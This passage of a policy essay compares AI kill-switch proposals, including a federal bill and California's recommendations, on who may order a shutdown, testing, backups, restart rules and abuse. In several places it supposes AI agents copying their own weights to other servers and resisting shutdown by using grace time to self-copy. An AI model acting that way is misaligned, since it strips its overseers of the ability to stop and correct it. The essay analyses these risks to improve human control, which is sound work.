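Several researchers object to the idea of a single kill switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that he would call it "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks it is "reductive" to describe a web of connected technologies as one switch.

This criticism applies more to the name than to the bills. Lieu's bill requires a set of abilities and a procedure for ordering their use. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that it creates no button in a government building and gives officials no direct access to developers' servers. But the name may lead voters to expect more than the bill can deliver. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down. It would be useful to know how many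 of them thought that ability would cover every copy of a model.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, says shutting down an AI system is "probably technically trivial" when people know which servers it is on, because someone can unplug a cable. He says shutting one down worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. The California report also acknowledges that models already running on independent servers elsewhere would be hard to disable.

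Supporters can reply that a switch is worth having even if it can't reach every model. The strongest models usually run on servers their developers own or rent for some months before an open-weight model catches up, and a switch works during that period. But it would be less useful against an agent that had already copied its weights elsewhere. In California's plan, testing whether a model can copy itself therefore matters as much as testing the switch.

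### When other services depend on the model

Shutting down a widely used model could stop work that has nothing to do with the danger. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. In June, Anthropic's customers could fall back on its other models, but that gets harder as more work moves to AI and the models run close to capacity. If one model handles 40% of a country's AI work and its rivals handle the rest, shutting it down and moving all its users to the rivals would increase their workload by 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 67%. The rivals may then slow down or fail as well, spreading the failure as an overloaded power line can bring down its neighbours.

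Under Lieu's bill, officials would consider both a backup and the risk to critical infrastructure. An earlier version of the same model is the easiest backup to arrange, since it takes similar requests and gives similar answers. It is also the most likely to have the same fault, as the two breakers at Salem had the same fault. A weaker model from another company would be a more independent backup, but a hospital would have to test its software with that model in advance and pay to keep it available.

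### Attack and abuse

An attacker who triggered a switch that stops an important service might do more damage than a rogue model, and a rival state would have an obvious reason to try. The risk grows as control of the switch becomes more centralized. With licensed chips, an attacker could steal the issuer's secret key to keep forbidden chips running, or jam the licensing messages to stop lawful ones. Lieu's bill carries less of this risk because the company's own staff have to carry out the order. They could first phone the department to confirm that the order was genuine, and a call of a few minutes would defeat most forgeries.

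Officials could also abuse the power. A government might threaten a shutdown to punish a company whose chatbot criticised it, or to get better terms on a contract. The bill's protections are the list of incidents, the consultation with two other officials, the report to Congress and the appeals court. The list is a weak protection because the bill defines concealment and unintended goals so broadly. The consultation may not help much, since the president appoints all three officials. The court is the strongest protection, but a case could take weeks, and the order stays in force during that time. California requires stronger evidence and lets a judge suspend the order, so it protects companies better but might take longer to stop a dangerous model.

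### Who decides

Vermeer doubts that companies would use a switch even if they had one. A shutdown costs money and gives competitors an advantage, so "the incentives are just not aligned", he told Hall. Nitzberg adds that people would have to decide before they had all the information. The word "switch" draws attention to the mechanism, but it is harder to decide who may use it on weak evidence and what happens to them if they are wrong.

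Kennedy's bill leaves the decision to shut down a model with the people who lose most from a shutdown. Lieu's moves it to officials, who know less about the model. They lose little from an unnecessary shutdown but could face severe blame for a disaster. California tries to use both groups by letting the company act first. This works if officials can tell quickly whether the company is dealing with the problem, but a company could say for days that it was investigating, as OpenAI could have done more or less honestly in July.

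None of the proposals clearly protects an engineer who stops a system on their own judgment and turns out to be wrong. The crews of the Tartan and Claymore platforms kept pumping oil towards Piper Alpha while it burned because they didn't think they could stop without an order. The California panel would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, but those protections cover people who report a problem, and an engineer on duty needs permission to stop the system.

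### Against the standard for a machine

The two most detailed plans can be compared on the points that matter for an emergency stop.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials, if the company can't or won't act |
| What justifies it | An incident that has occurred | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious loss of control |
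| Testing beforehand | Not required in the draft | Regular independent tests |
| State after the stop | Backup or earlier version, if officials require it | Least restrictive measure that removes the threat |
| Restart | No rule | Officials withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed |

The biggest weakness in the federal draft is that it doesn't require companies to test the shutdown procedure. Companies change their systems constantly, and a change could break the procedure without anyone noticing. If that happened once every five years on average and the company tested once a year, the usual formula would give a probability of failure on demand of 0.2 × 1 / 2, or one in ten. Monthly tests would reduce it to 0.2 × (1/12) / 2, or about one in 120. The department could require tests when it writes its rules, perhaps starting with a small share of users so that a drill doesn't disrupt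 a hospital.

Neither plan settles how to safely stop an agent in the middle of a task. Machine builders choose between cutting the power at once and slowing the machine down first. Similarly, an agent moving a company's records might get 60 seconds to finish or undo its last step. But if the agent is resisting shutdown, it could use that time to copy itself. A company would need both kinds of stop, and a rule requiring staff to use the immediate one whenever they suspected resistance.

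Releasing an emergency stop on a factory machine doesn't restart it, because restarting takes a separate command. California's rule covers withdrawing a shutdown order, which corresponds to the release, but not restarting the model. Officials could therefore withdraw an order because an attack had ended, even if nobody yet knew why the model had taken part. OpenAI did much the same when it resumed its evaluations in July. The federal draft has no restart rule, so a company could again spend weeks negotiating with officials over what it had to fix, as Anthropic did in June.
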